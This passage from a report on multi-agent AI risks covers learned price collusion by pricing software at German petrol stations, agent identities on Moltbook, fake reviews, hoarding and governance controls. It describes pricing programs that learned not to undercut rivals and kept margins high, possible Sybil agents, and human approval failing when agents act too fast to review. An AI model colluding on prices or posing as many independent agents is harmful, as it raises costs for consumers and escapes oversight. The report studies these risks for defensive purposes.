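| Laws written by agents | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Rarely saves a group under severe scarcity |
| Training against exploiters | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Weak against a defector that ignores punishment |
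| Visible reputation in the apple game | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Almost no effect on the harvest |
| Quotas and shared harvest rules | Untested | Untested | Untested | Assumes that agents comply |
| Taxes in Cleanup | Untested | Untested | Untested | High rates slow learning |
| Binding contracts | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | One agent can veto a contract |

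## Observations of deployed systems

In most of the experiments, the researchers set up the attack themselves, so they knew which agents were attacking. Outside the laboratory, investigators have to infer attacks from prices, account records and reviews. The most detailed evidence is about cartels and comes from German petrol stations.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that learns how to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale fuel prices. Stations don't usually reveal whether they use it, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

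Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil-price shocks and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this condition. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's arrival.

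Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest. A new manager, for example, might install it and also raise margins in other ways. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, and this decision shouldn't depend on who manages any one station. Measured this way, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

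Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 percent, compared with areas where no station adopted. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, instead gives 30 percent in its notice for a talk by Ershov, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a 2020 draft of the study that gives 28 percent for areas with two stations.

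In the two-firm market of Fish and colleagues, a 40 percent higher margin would raise the price from 1.47 to 1.66 and give a profit gain of 0.6. Q-learners mostly achieved gains of 0.7 to 0.9. The comparison is rough because German stations may already have charged more than the competitive price before 2017.

### Rival explanations for the higher margins

The study found no increase in margins at stations that had no competitors or that adopted the software alone. Better demand forecasts should have raised margins in both cases, so these results count against forecasting as the explanation for the increase elsewhere. The results for stations without competitors also count against the possibility that brands raised prices everywhere when they introduced the software.

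Faster pricing is another possible cause. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. In Germany, margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted it, so speed alone does not fully explain the effect.

The researchers suspect that the software learned not to undercut. Clark and Ershov report that after every station in an area adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The method may produce part of this result, since a faster response to competitors is one of the four signs of adoption, but it doesn't explain why only responses to price cuts changed. In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins started to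 rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station area had adopted the software. This delay would make sense if the software needed time to learn.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that the study can't observe the learning inside the software. It also proves that Q-learners can maintain high prices without punishing anyone, as long as each program rates the high price above all others. A single program that prefers a different price is enough to move the market away from the high price. This could explain why margins rose only when all stations adopted the software, but not why stations started matching price cuts.

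It is also unclear whether competing stations used the same software. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, raised this point about an early draft of the study. If they did, one vendor could be setting prices for both stations using information from each. Clark and Ershov compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a third party.

German rules may have made coordination easier. Since August 2013, filling stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the data to apps that help drivers find cheap petrol. Software can use the same data to detect a competitor's price cut at once, whereas the firms in Stigler's theory struggle to detect secret cuts.

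Quick detection also leaves a cheater less time to profit. In the earlier two-firm example, a cartel needs a discount factor of at least 0.53 per round, so it fails if the factor is 0.4. If the firms can respond twice as fast, each round is half as long and the factor rises to the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63, so the cartel can last.

### From petrol stations to learning agents

The study supports the general finding that competing pricing programs can raise prices, but it is weaker evidence about any particular kind of program. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. They also cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down outside the programs' training environment. The German software predates today's language models, so the study can't confirm the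 experiments with GPT-4 or Claude.

People rather than programs seem to have made the agreements that investigators have found evidence of. Bichler and colleagues describe a cartel of poster sellers in the UK that used simple pricing programs to coordinate their prices on Amazon. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far fit the usual legal model, in which firms agree to collude.

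### Many agents per owner on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and build up a reputation score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone in January 2026. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so anyone could have added millions with a simple program.

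Owning many agents is a Sybil attack only if the owner passes them off as independent. Moltbook displayed owners' Twitter handles on profiles, so a visitor could have noticed that two agents had the same owner. A person might have an innocent reason to run several agents, such as giving each one a different task.

The average also doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners. It would still be 88 if 99.9 percent of owners had one agent each and the remaining 17 had about 87,000 each. That would be more suspicious than every owner having 88, but even those 17 owners might have left most of their agents idle.

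Better evidence of an attack would be a group of agents that shared an owner, appeared independent and voted for one another. Wiz investigated the site's security, not its voting patterns. One record it published shows an agent with more than 500,000 karma but only 18 followers. This looks odd, but the record doesn't show who cast the votes.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the agents were autonomous. Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority were not, but one person can run 88 agents that all act on their own. A better reason to doubt the agents' autonomy is that people could post as agents and Moltbook had no way to check, although this doesn't show how many did.

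Even the figure of 17,000 is uncertain, because it counts accounts and one person could have opened several. The database also exposed the secret tokens that agents used to prove their identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an agent's valid token could act on that agent's behalf. While the tokens were exposed, even an accurate record of who owned each agent couldn't show who had written a post.

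Moltbook supports the prediction that people will create many identities when identities are free, but it isn't evidence of how much harm those identities do.

### The cost of fake reviews

Research on fake reviews comes closer to measuring that harm. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) identified products on Amazon whose sellers bought fake reviews. They also surveyed shoppers about how common they thought fakes were, with incentives for careful answers. They used the results to model how shoppers choose products, then simulated the market under different policies.

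In the simulations, fake reviews left shoppers worse off, moved sales from honest to dishonest sellers and ultimately hurt Amazon too. Most of the harm to shoppers came from misinformation, which led them to buy worse products. Mistrust also harms shoppers, because those who doubt all ratings may ignore truthful ones. But when shoppers rely less on ratings, sellers compete harder on price, which largely offsets this harm.

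Fake reviews can come from real people as well as from Sybil identities. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that sellers buy them in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. If the reviewers are real people with one account each, a proof-of-personhood check would accept them all. Such reviewers are more like bribed voters, because they are real people whose opinions aren't independent.

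Amazon also has a weak incentive to stop fake reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study found that quietly removing them, as Amazon does now, hurts its short-run revenue the most, because it loses the inflated sales without making shoppers trust its ratings more. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to be believed. A defence that relies on the platform to enforce its rules may therefore be weaker in practice than in a simulation where enforcement is automatic.

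### Unused resources and hoarding

None of these studies measured hoarding, so they can't show whether deployed agents keep computing power, quotas or bookings they don't use. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team that exhausts its daily software credit, but this is closer to over-harvesting because the agents spend the credit instead of storing it.

Usage records would help to identify hoarding, but unused capacity can be a sensible reserve. Suppose an agent needs 30 processors on nine days out of ten and 90 on the tenth. If it always reserves 90, it uses only 40 percent of them on average. The reserve is reasonable if the agent can't get more processors at short notice. If it can, and other agents need the idle processors, it is hoarding. An investigator would need to know what the agent expected to need, how quickly it could have got more, and which other requests the provider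 had turned down.

### What observation cannot settle

Prices alone don't reveal intent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Neither seller could expect to profit from such a price, so collusion is unlikely. Clark and Ershov, writing about the petrol market, know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms they discuss.

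Investigators also can't observe the same market without the suspected attack. Assad and colleagues had to compare adopters with other stations, and Gandhi and colleagues had to simulate Amazon under other policies. Both approaches depend on assumptions. For example, if brands that adopted the software also changed how they priced against local competitors, Assad and colleagues could have mistaken the effect of that change for the effect of the software. There is no comparison for Moltbook, because nobody has observed the same network with one agent per owner.

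Platforms often hold the records that connect identities to their owners, but outsiders rarely see those records. Wiz could count the owners behind Moltbook's accounts only because of a security failure. For the petrol market, Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, which would show whether competing stations use the same vendor.

### Controls across organisations

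Existing competition law covers firms that agree to collude through software. Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices then rise. They suggest that authorities test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* mentions another proposal, a statistical audit that a regulator could apply to the data that pricing programs collect.

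For language-model agents, the 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues groups controls by how much common governance the agents share.

| Governance | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An internal system for processing claims | That organisation, across the whole system |
| Several organisations agree on shared rules | A marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them through the shared rules |
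| No central authority | The open internet | Many parties, through public infrastructure and collective action |

Some of these controls already exist. The software around a language model can require human approval before the agent acts, and an organisation that sends agents onto the open internet can restrict them to a narrow range of tasks. Approval is less useful when agents act faster than people can review their actions, a problem Reid and colleagues list among the possible failures.

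Other controls depend on standards for agent identity and methods for evaluating groups of agents, and Reid and colleagues identify gaps in both. Without reliable identity standards, organisations will have trouble telling whether ten outside agents have ten principals or one. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that future models may not have, and that some of the gaps are beyond what individual organisations or voluntary coalitions can close.

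Moltbook's operator could have made mass registration harder without a new standard, by limiting how fast people registered agents or by verifying the agents' owners. Wiz mentions both as possible safeguards, but the repairs it lists closed the database and included neither.
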